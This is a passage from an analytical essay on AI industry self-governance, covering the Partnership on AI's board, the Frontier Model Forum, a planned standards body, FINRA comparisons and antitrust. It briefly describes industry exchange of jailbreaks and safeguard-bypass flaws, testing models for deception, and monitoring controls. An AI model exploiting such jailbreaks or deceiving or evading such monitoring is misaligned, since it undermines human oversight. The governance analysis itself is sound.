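Lyons replied in an interview with VentureBeat (2020) that changing an industry's practices takes a long time, that a process with many kinds of members can't be rushed, and that the Partnership had only two years of program work behind it. She said some corporate members had already made "incremental choices" because of the Partnership. She cited work on fairness and transparency and a contest for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake videos), in which Facebook and Microsoft took part. She declined to name the companies involved in the fairness and transparency work, which makes her claim hard to check. The Partnership also seldom disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so outsiders could not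 tell whose views had prevailed.

Two months later Horvitz, by then chair of the board, announced in the Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (2020) that Lyons would leave at the end of January 2021. The statement does not connect her departure with Access Now's resignation.

The more important change came about five years after the founding, when the Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board* announced that the board would grow to 18 members over three years, keep its balance between companies and public-benefit organisations, and open the company seats to businesses other than the founders. Opening those seats mattered because every company director on an earlier roster, the Partnership on AI's *Meet the Team*, came from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM or Microsoft. Carol Rose of the ACLU chaired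 the committee that nominated new directors, which gave a civil society director some control over who joined the board. Later appointments brought in people from philanthropy, finance, civil society and academia, and an expert on workers' rights.

Under Ikenberry's theory, this comes close to a sign of genuine self-restraint. The founders gave up a privilege they could probably have kept, since they held half the votes on the board that changed the rule. But the privilege was no longer worth much, because a board seat brought no power over anyone's products. The reform also did little about Access Now's main complaint, because it changed who could sit on the board but not members' obligations.

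### Equal seats and unequal influence

The voting rule alone could give either half of the Partnership's original board far more power than the other. Suppose that a proposal needed seven of the twelve votes. If every director voted independently, each would have a twelfth of the voting power, and the two halves would be equal. But if the six company directors always voted together while the six non-profit directors voted independently, the companies would need only one non-profit director to agree with them.

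The Banzhaf index measures this advantage. The company bloc would have a swing in 63 coalitions, one for every possible group of one or more non-profit directors. Each non-profit director would have a swing only in the coalition where they were the bloc's sole ally. The bloc would therefore have 63 of 69 swings, or 91% of the voting power, with half of the seats.

The same arithmetic would favor the non-profits if they were united and the companies were not. It is hard to know which side was more united. The companies compete with each other and must have disagreed about many things, but they probably had similar interests on whether members should accept binding duties. An economist, a foundation officer and a civil liberties lawyer have less reason to vote alike.

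Members had equal power to block, but on facial recognition that power was worth much more to the companies than to the advocacy groups. The ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, all members at the time, had led or supported bans. Amazon and Microsoft, also members, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership produced an educational resource about facial recognition but took no position on its use. Lyons explained that the Partnership decides case by case where it can have the most effect. But deadlock favors members who are content with the status quo, and here it meant the companies could keep selling. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to American police in June 2020, according to VentureBeat, but they announced this during the largest protests in the country's history. The protests seem a likelier cause than anything the Partnership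 did.

The Partnership did take a firm position on other subjects, such as opposing the use of algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. Agreement may have been easier there because the founding companies had less at stake. This is a guess, but it would explain why the same members could agree on one technology used by the justice system and not on another.

Members' departures also had unequal effects, because the Partnership loses funding when a company leaves and some credibility when a rights group does. By 2020 more than half of its hundred or so members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members that year, but the 2025 annual report doesn't list them as partners. It still lists the ACLU and many universities and research institutes. Groups leave coalitions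 for many reasons, including lack of time, so the absences don't prove that others shared Access Now's view. They do leave the Partnership with fewer of the organisations most inclined to campaign against its corporate members.

Equal seats probably gave the non-profit directors enough power to stop the Partnership from endorsing something they strongly opposed. But they could not use those seats to change what Amazon or Facebook sold, which is what Access Now had hoped for.

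### A body for developers only

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023. Google and Microsoft were also founders of the Partnership. In the joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the companies praised the Partnership's work and promised to explore ways of supporting it. By founding the Forum, they showed that they could create a body on AI safety without needing civil society's consent. They did not simply abandon the Partnership for the Forum, since five of the Forum's six current members, all except Anthropic, are still partners there.

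The Forum's founders required members to develop and deploy frontier models, demonstrate a strong commitment to their safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. These criteria excluded campaign groups. The announcement defined frontier models as ones that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition would also have excluded developers whose models only matched the most advanced ones.

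The founders have since loosened the definition. On its website the Frontier Model Forum now counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. A company can therefore be some way behind the leaders and still qualify. The current safety test is more detailed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page. An applicant must:

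- publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them;
- show that it has safety reviews that could delay or suspend the deployment of a model;
- show that it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to supporting its work financially for at least three years.

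The first requirement also screens applicants by belief, since a developer that considers these risks exaggerated would have to publicly acknowledge them before it could join. Nationality is not among the criteria, though all six members are American.

When the Frontier Model Forum launched, Futurism noted that Meta and Elon Musk's new AI company were missing. According to the Forum's announcement, Meta and Amazon joined on 20 May 2024 after showing that they were building toward or deploying frontier models and had a record of including safety measures in development. They seem to have joined on the same formal terms as the founders. The Forum's first US tax return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024 and is reproduced by Siviq, describes a single class of voting members, each of which can appoint one director.

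Later corporate members thus had more say in the Forum than in the early Partnership, where the founders kept the company seats for about five years. If the Forum's board decides by simple majority, the four founders can still outvote Amazon and Meta, but only when all four agree, since one founder siding with the two newcomers would produce a tie. This is about as evenly as a charter can distribute votes among developers.

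The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the category in American tax law for business leagues and trade associations, which exist to promote their members' common interests. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities. Member fees fund the Forum, which took in $2 million in its first year and $3 million in the 2025 financial year. These totals are consistent with four members and then six each paying $500,000, though the Forum has not published its fee. Each member gets a board seat and apparently cannot buy a second, though it might be able to in consortia that sell board seats at different prices.

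The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member company, four of whom work in policy or public affairs. The Forum's tax return for its first year lists five voting directors and classes four as independent, although they worked for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. For tax purposes, independence mainly means that a director gets no pay or other significant financial benefit from the organisation itself. The fifth director was apparently Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director.

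In the launch announcement, the founders promised to establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives, to help guide the Forum's strategy. They also planned to consult civil society and governments on the Forum's design. More than three years later there is no sign of that board, and the founders very likely never created it. The Forum's description of its governance mentions only the executive director and an operating board of members' representatives, and the 2025 annual report lists no advisers. The advisory board could only have advised, so the founders seem to have dropped even a weak form of outside influence, and nobody outside the Forum had the standing to insist on it.

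### What the Forum does, and who decides

Information sharing is the Forum's most distinctive work. In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, narrow and restricted to members. By February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards) and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous requests in biology and cybersecurity. It plans to let other frontier companies take part in a trial.

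The AI Safety Fund pays for outside research. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, including the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, created it in late 2023 as a $12 million initiative. Its first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second gave more than $5.2 million to 11 more in November 2025. One grant helped produce a 322-question test of whether AI models can give practical help with laboratory problems in virology. Regulators and academics can also use the questions.

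The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it would wind down, and the Forum then took over. Since Meridian's closure prompted the change, there is no reason to suspect the companies of wanting it. Still, an organisation that six developers oversee now manages grants for research that may embarrass those developers, and the philanthropists who helped pay for the fund have no seats on the Forum's board.

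The Frontier Model Forum's newest project is a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Anyone may comment on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the Forum will then review the feedback "in consultation with our members" and include what it considers relevant, so the staff and members decide which comments to use.

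A common severity scale would help in cases like that of Anthropic's model Fable, which went offline in June 2026 after Amazon had supposedly found a jailbreak. A week later, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, it was still unclear whether the jailbreak was severe, or whether it was one at all. Both companies belong to the Forum and supported the new framework. They know more about such cases than almost anyone, but they also have a large stake in where the line between minor and severe falls. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, which would be a better check if some of the assessors had no model of their own to protect.

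### Speed and secrecy against a wider say

The best argument for a developers-only body is that some information is dangerous to spread. A working jailbreak is useful both to the engineers who can block it and to anyone who wants to exploit it. The Partnership's members include the Associated Press, the BBC and dozens of advocacy groups, and no company would give them a list of ways to get past its safeguards. Rivals also worry about giving away trade secrets and breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Forum's lawyers had to create protections against both risks before members would share anything.

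Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that extending channels whose users already trust each other would be faster and more effective than creating new institutions. Less than four months later, three of the Forum's members were reported to be planning a new standards body, so they may not have found the Forum sufficient.

The record on speed is mixed. The Forum published its first brief within three months of its launch, and its *Publications* page listed 18 briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026. The Partnership took more than two years to begin engaging with specific policy questions. But the Forum needed twenty months to agree on information sharing, which was one of its founding purposes. Its staff spent much of the final year working out the scope and legal protections with the companies' experts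 and lawyers, so leaving out civil society could not have saved much of that time.

Secrecy is a good reason for engineers to exchange jailbreaks in private, but a weaker reason to keep outsiders off the Forum's board. Outside directors could set priorities, check the finances and ask why a project was late without seeing any jailbreak. The Forum already brings outside biosafety experts into regular working groups, so it evidently can work with people its members don't employ. Those experts can offer advice but have no vote on what the Forum does with it.

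A developers-only board could also give too much weight to risks that threaten developers. Meserole's testimony includes a section on "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one without permission. This can be a real safety problem, because the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards, but it is also a commercial problem for the Forum's members. A board that included non-developers might reach the same conclusion about distillation, but outsiders would have more reason to trust it. By contrast, the Forum's focus on weapons and cyberattacks leaves out most of what Access Now and the Partnership argued about, including surveillance and effects on workers.

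The Forum also decides, in effect, what the public should learn. In a brief reflecting preliminary thinking among its member companies, it proposes tiers for the results of biological safety tests, with some open to everyone, some limited to trusted experts, and some kept private. Some secrecy is plainly right, but the public, which would suffer from a mistake, had no part in setting these tiers. Sharing with governments is voluntary too. In a brief on reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says these exchanges may be informal, with developers and officials agreeing on what is useful to share.

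The Forum has no legal power to govern anybody, so defenders can argue that nobody needs a vote in it. It has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific measures. But he recommended that policymakers build on existing channels instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust law. The Forum has also published five comments on government plans and draft standards. If its definitions end up in regulations or official standards, they will apply to people who had no say in them. A source in Confino's (2023) article on the launch argued that policymakers, not the organisation, are responsible for preventing undue influence. That is partly fair, but policymakers depend on the Forum's member companies for much of what they know about frontier models.

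### What each can make a member do

Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model, but the Forum asks more of companies that want to join.

| Requirement | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Companies contribute yearly | Fees, with a commitment of at least three years |
| Publish safety guidelines | No | Yes, to gain entry |
| Accept outside evaluation of a particular model | No | No, but an applicant must show support for such evaluations |
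| Share news of a danger | No | No, sharing is voluntary |
| Delay or withdraw a model | No | No, but an applicant's own reviews must be able to |
| Follow the body's recommendations | No | No |

The Frontier Model Forum, which has no civil society representatives on its board, thus has stricter membership conditions than the Partnership on AI. The Partnership wanted a large and varied membership, and strict conditions would have put applicants off. The Forum's founders could set a test that they expected to pass themselves and that would be at least as burdensome for later applicants. The published criteria include no penalty for a member that passes the test and later lets its safety reviews lapse.

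The Forum's members have a reason to stay that the Partnership's members lack. Under the 2025 agreement only members receive the shared information, so a company that left would presumably stop hearing about flaws that its rivals had found, some of which might affect its own models. That reason will weaken if the trial with other frontier companies goes well, since a company could then get much of the information without joining. Nvidia and xAI are an early test. They agreed, with the other signatories of the White House accord, to coordinate through the Forum, but neither was among the six members that Meserole listed in June 2026. Unless they have joined since, they have no director on its board and do not have to meet its entry conditions.

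## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum when they began planning another body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Forum mainly helps its members exchange information. SAFA would write standards for developers and for the auditors who examine them, so it could greatly affect companies that never join. The founders first wanted the US government to supervise SAFA but have since decided to go ahead without that supervision.

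### From a federal proposal to a private plan

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed testing models before release. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and is now its chair. He wanted the United States to set up either a partnership with federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that makes and enforces rules for its members.

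The body would start by choosing benchmarks, and any developer whose model scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier lab. These labs would voluntarily share each new model up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger seemed serious enough.

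A voluntary arrangement would thus become mandatory, and developers who joined early would have helped write tests that later entrants had to pass. Hassabis partly anticipated this problem. He wanted the body to eventually write its own tests and keep them from the labs, though his stated reason was to stop developers from tuning their models to the tests.

The companies had good reason to want fixed rules that summer. In June an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted, hoping to avoid the same treatment. Without a standards body, the companies faced unpredictable government action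 at short notice, which made even a demanding body attractive. Hassabis hoped to have the standards body running before the end of the year.

The heads of the three companies disagreed about who should have final authority. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that, like the Federal Aviation Administration, could block a release, and he wanted it to have that power from the agency's first day. Sam Altman of OpenAI favored an international forum led by the US. Hassabis's plan gave the government less direct control than Amodei's, since industry would fund the body and the government would oversee it.

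The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that private talks about a standards body began before Amodei publicly called for a slowdown on 12 September. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

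By then the federal version was in trouble. The White House had told the three companies to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's employees that the industry would have to create the body without relying on the US government to lead, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. When The Information reported the plan for a private body on 24 September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

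As of early December 2026, SAFA still appears to be a plan. None of the three companies seems to have announced its launch, and the target date has not passed.

### What the founders have not settled

The companies have published no charter, so nobody outside the working group can say how SAFA would divide votes, whom it would admit, or what it could do to a member that broke its rules. People familiar with the plan say SAFA would set qualifications for independent auditors, support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and define what the companies' voluntary promises require in practice.

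The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department already does so through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but some in the group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test thoroughly. SAFA could influence every audit just by approving auditors, without access to the models. If it also ran tests, its staff would have access to unreleased products of companies that compete with its founders, and those companies would want strong guarantees before handing anything over.

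The founders may be closer to choosing leaders than to choosing rules. For chief executive, they considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. This mix of candidates suggests that the founders want a body acceptable to both parties, but it is little indication of how independent the body would be.

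The possible scientific advisers show how hard independence is to achieve in a small field. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives METR as an example of the evaluators that companies should let in, so Barnes could end up advising a body that decides whether organisations like her own qualify. Paul Christiano advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Their expertise makes both obvious candidates, and a rule that excluded everyone with such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

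Hassabis told Axios that he envisioned a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. His essay called only for a board that "includes" independent technical experts and open-source representatives, a requirement that a board of two experts, one open-source developer and six company executives would meet. Even a majority's independence would depend on who appointed it. If the founders alone could nominate directors and decide whether to reappoint them, directors who wanted another term would have a reason to avoid displeasing the founders.

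### How American brokers came to regulate themselves

Both the July proposal and the September plan took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes violations. Brokers pay for it and had a large part in founding its predecessor, but government was involved from the start.

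In the 1930s thousands of securities dealers did business outside the stock exchanges, far more than the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could easily supervise. The Maloney Act of 1938 let these dealers form associations that would police their own members under SEC oversight. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year.

Joining was formally voluntary, but the Act gave dealers a strong incentive to do so. It let an association forbid its members to offer non-members better terms than they offered the public. Suppose dealers sold a bond to one another for $98 and to the public for $100. A member could buy it for $98 and earn $2 by selling it to the public, while a non-member would have to pay $100 and would earn nothing. This is go-it-alone power backed by a statute. In 1983, after about 45 years of voluntary membership, Congress required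 nearly every broker that deals with the public to join.

SEC oversight gives brokers and their customers some protection from the association. FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of them before they take effect. Since 1975 the SEC has also been able to change the association's rules on its own initiative. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court, so competitors do not have the final say over its business.

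These arrangements don't guarantee that misconduct will be caught. Bernard Madoff's firm was a member for decades, and neither the association nor the SEC discovered his fraud before he confessed in 2008. Still, when the association makes a bad rule or an unfair decision, a public body can correct it.

### The vote that ended equal votes

For most of NASD's history, each member firm had one vote in board elections. Small firms made up the great majority of members, so they could outvote the large ones if they voted together. In 2007 NASD needed to change its bylaws to merge with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. A majority of the firms that voted accepted the changes, and the merged organisation became FINRA.

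The new board had 23 seats. Eleven went to public directors, who came from outside the industry, ten to industry directors, and two to the chief executives of the merging regulators. Member firms elected seven of the ten industry directors. Small firms, with up to 150 brokers, chose three of them, medium firms chose one, and large firms, with at least 500 brokers, chose three. The other three industry seats went to appointed directors from particular parts of the business. Each firm still had one vote, but could use it only for the seats of its own size class.

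In round numbers roughly proportional to the membership at the time, if 4,500 small firms elect three directors and 200 large firms elect another three, there is one seat for every 1,500 small firms and one for every 67 large firms. A large firm's vote then carries more than twenty times the weight of a small firm's. A defender of the change could reasonably argue that one firm, one vote had given large firms too little influence, since they employ most of the brokers and serve most of the customers. But that is an argument for weighted voting, and small firms had joined under a rule that gave every firm an equal vote.

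Small firms had enough votes to block the change but did not block it. NASD argued that one regulator would be cheaper and simpler than two, and many members evidently valued that more than their collective majority. One small firm, Standard Investment Chartered, objected to losing power and later sued, alleging that NASD had misled members before the vote. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that NASD was immune from the suit because it had acted as a regulator.

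SAFA's founders may well adopt equal votes among members, as the Forum apparently did. NASD's history suggests paying more attention to who can change the rule later. It also shows how much of the model the September plan leaves out:

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | September plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal statute | US initiative with federal oversight | Agreement among three companies |
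| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers dealing with the public | Voluntary testing at first, compulsory later | Voluntary |
| Approval of rules | SEC | Federal oversight, details open | No government approval |
| Board | More public than industry directors | Independent experts and open-source representatives | Undisclosed |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and bans | Eventually, no access to the US market | Undisclosed |
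| Appeals | SEC, then federal courts | Not specified | Undisclosed |

Some of these gaps would make SAFA weaker. Without compulsory membership, SAFA could not put a developer out of business by expelling it. The lack of an outside authority to approve SAFA's rules is more worrying, because customers or insurers could still make its certificate a practical necessity. Developers would then face much of the compulsion that FINRA's members face, with no equivalent of the SEC to appeal to.

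### The cartel objection

Aidan Gomez of Cohere accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" and used credit ratings as his example. In 1975 the SEC gave private ratings official weight when it began to rely on those from agencies it considered nationally recognized. For decades it had no clear procedure for recognizing new agencies, and three agencies still issue the great majority of ratings. Companies that sell bonds usually pay for their own ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest grades to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

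The comparison raises a concern about SAFA because developers, like bond issuers, would pay the people who assess them. SAFA's founders would also help decide which auditors qualified, a power that bond issuers never had. An important difference is that the US government gave credit ratings much of their influence, whereas no government has promised to rely on SAFA's standards. Gomez has a commercial interest in weakening his rivals' plan, and the founders have one in defending it, so the objection should be judged on how such a body would work.

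Economists have a theory of how the authority might harm competitors. Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in 1983 that a firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs even when its own costs rise too. A rule that hurts the rivals more is enough, so the firm does not have to sell below cost, as in a price war.

Suppose a standard requires audits that cost every developer $20 million a year. A leader with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on audits. A challenger with $200 million in revenue and $15 million in profit would make a loss and leave the market. If the leader picked up half of the challenger's sales at a 40% profit margin, it would gain $40 million, twice what its audits cost. If each developer instead paid 0.1% of its revenue, the leader would still pay $20 million, but the challenger would pay only $200,000 and survive.

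David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, makes the same point about fixed costs in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. He calls Amodei's plans for legislation "regulatory capture" and argues that big labs can absorb costs that makers of small custom models could not. The cost argument is weaker against Hassabis's version of the standards body, which exempts any model below the frontier thresholds, including a small model that a business adapts for its own use.

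The developers most at risk are those just reaching the threshold. They would pay the full cost of testing before they had the leaders' revenue, and the body would decide where the threshold lay. aicentral observes in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model clears it. Standards can also favor one way of doing business over another. A company that runs its models on its own servers can fix a flaw after release, while a developer of downloadable models cannot recall the copies. If the second developer's three competitors wrote a test that allowed for later fixes, it would favor the first company, perhaps for sound safety reasons.

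A 1980 dispute about electrical wiring shows that this danger is real. A private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubing for wires in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. Makers of steel tubing recruited about 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The recruits followed the association's rules, which did not prevent people with a commercial interest from deciding what was safe. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the leading maker of steel tubing.

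### Where antitrust law draws the line

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common standard against the harm to competition. When competitors agree to fix prices or restrict output, courts generally condemn the agreement without this weighing.

Joint work on AI safety can fall almost anywhere between these extremes. Telling a rival about a security flaw is probably legal. A shared test open to any developer is easier to defend than an agreement to refuse business to developers that fail it. An agreement to delay new models looks most like a restriction on output, even if its purpose is to prevent a catastrophe. Hassabis wanted his standards body to be able to coordinate such a delay. Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government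 support.

The companies do not fully agree on whether they need a government waiver. Anthropic had proposed a limited one. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the three companies could work together on safety without one, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds, because the talks he described seemed to concern safety work more than a joint slowdown.

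Outside opinion on an antitrust waiver is also divided. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law allows more collective safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asked contributors to consider the hardest case, an agreement among competitors to slow new capabilities, and say whether it is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection.

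The lack of official guidance adds to the difficulty. In December 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had described some arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge. They began an inquiry into new guidelines in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, but had not issued a replacement when aicentral wrote in July.

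Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The proposal has reportedly become part of the annual defense bill. It would help the Forum, whose members already exchange this kind of information, but would apparently do much less for SAFA, because writing standards and approving auditors go well beyond sharing information.

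Losing federal oversight therefore weakened the founders' protection from antitrust law as well as their prestige. Since 1975 the Supreme Court has held that antitrust law sometimes does not apply where the SEC actively supervises a securities body's conduct. Without such supervision, the body is exposed to antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange had made its members cut their direct wires to two nonmember dealers in Dallas and would not explain why. The Court ruled that this violated the Sherman Act, in part because the Exchange had given the dealers no chance to answer the charges against them.

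The same exposure protects developers outside SAFA. If SAFA excluded a rival without good reason, the rival could sue, and the founders would have to justify the exclusion to a judge. A broad exemption would remove that protection. The exemption would be easier to defend if Congress also gave a public agency the power the SEC has over FINRA to review rules and hear appeals. Without such an agency, an exemption would leave outsiders worse off than brokers under FINRA.

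### How the companies answer

The theory of raising rivals' costs allows for sacrifices by the leader, so the founders can only partly answer it by replying that safety rules cost them money too. Anthropic, for example, recently pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, a real sacrifice in a fast-moving business. Who is burdened most also depends on the rule. A fixed audit fee burdens small developers most, whereas a limit on how fast the best models may improve first restricts whoever is ahead and gives others time to catch up.

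Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei writes that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to persuade companies to take part, but it is also close to what a critic would expect from a leading company that hoped to keep its position. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two motives apart.

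The founders could also open SAFA to everyone. Hassabis wrote that any organisation, in any country, could become a "frontier lab", a label he thought would carry prestige, by building a good enough model, whether or not it published the model for download. Qualifying would subject a developer to the tests, but he did not say that it would also give the developer a vote on them. NASD admitted thousands of firms, but their influence within it depended on how it allocated seats. Opening SAFA would answer Gomez much better if every developer that met the threshold got the same vote as Google and the founders could not later withdraw it.

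The best reply is probably that the government would not act. The companies asked for federal oversight, the administration told them to find consensus first, and the executive order stalled. If they had waited, there might have been no common standards while models improved quickly. This justifies starting without the government, but it doesn't justify every feature of SAFA's design. Three companies could still invite outside directors, publish draft rules for comment and let an independent panel hear appeals. They could also write into the charter that SAFA would submit to a public supervisor as soon as one existed. They would give up little by agreeing to this now if they want federal oversight as much as they have said.

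### Two pledges that created no body

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came five days after the report about SAFA. Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed it, which brought it closer to the industry consensus that the administration had demanded. It gained this wider support through less demanding terms. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

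The Accord covers internal controls as well as outside evaluation and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The board committee receives reports from this team and the outside evaluator, and makes sure the problems get fixed.

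Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor and prescribes no common way of testing. Six companies could all comply by hiring six different auditors, even if one spent months trying to make a model misbehave and another mostly read documents. SAFA's proposed qualifications for auditors would fill this gap. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is much of SAFA's purpose. Meta, Nvidia and xAI may therefore prefer to work on standards in those meetings, where they already have a place, and see little need for a body that three competitors designed.

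At the 3 December meeting that set the deadline for hiring auditors, the companies also agreed to publish, by the end of the month, a timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to a White House statement in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). These deadlines make broken promises easier to notice, but the companies still set their own standards.

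A day later King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon attended, and the companies had helped draft the ten principles after a first meeting in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them. No company has formally signed, and the document has no enforcement or reporting requirement, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). Royal sources took the companies' help with drafting and their attendance at the reception as evidence of support.

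The principles ask for more than the Accord does. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern", which is almost a summary of Gomez's complaint. Another requires that humans make any decision to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes a principle under which developers and deployers share "proportionate responsibility" for foreseeable harms. That wording was much easier to accept in a document nobody had to sign than in a contract, where companies might have hesitated because a court could decide what it meant.

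Neither pledge lets one company control another, so neither can be the kind of cartel Gomez fears. But they also give the public no way to make a company do anything. SAFA could do more good than either, because a common standard with qualified auditors would let outsiders compare developers. But the standard and auditors would also give SAFA's founders power over other companies.

### Verifiers that a statute creates

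The FRONTIER Act provides for independent verifiers by statute, so their role would not depend on developers' consent. Under the Accord, an auditor has a role only because a company agreed to hire one, and under SAFA, an auditor would need approval from a body that developers had founded. Under a statute, legislators can decide who qualifies as a verifier, what a developer must show it, and who can revoke its approval. A developer that objects can lobby or sue, but it cannot opt out. The Act would impose oversight on developers, but like Australia's planned law, it would be accountable to voters in a way that SAFA would not.

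Amodei has also come to favor legislation. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that the law require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. He argued that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied. This counts against the idea that he wants a private club, although a law, like a private standard, can raise rivals' costs. Senators from both parties have been negotiating a bill that would require safeguards and give the federal government a role in testing. By the beginning of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, these efforts had produced no new law.

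A statute alone would not solve the problem in Gomez's example. Credit-rating agencies had official recognition when they misjudged the mortgage securities, and the sellers of those securities had chosen and paid them. If developers may choose their own verifiers, a strict one could lose business to a lenient one. Legislators could reduce that risk by having a public agency assign verifiers and collect the fees from developers.

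## The Agentic AI Foundation and other consortia with paid board seats

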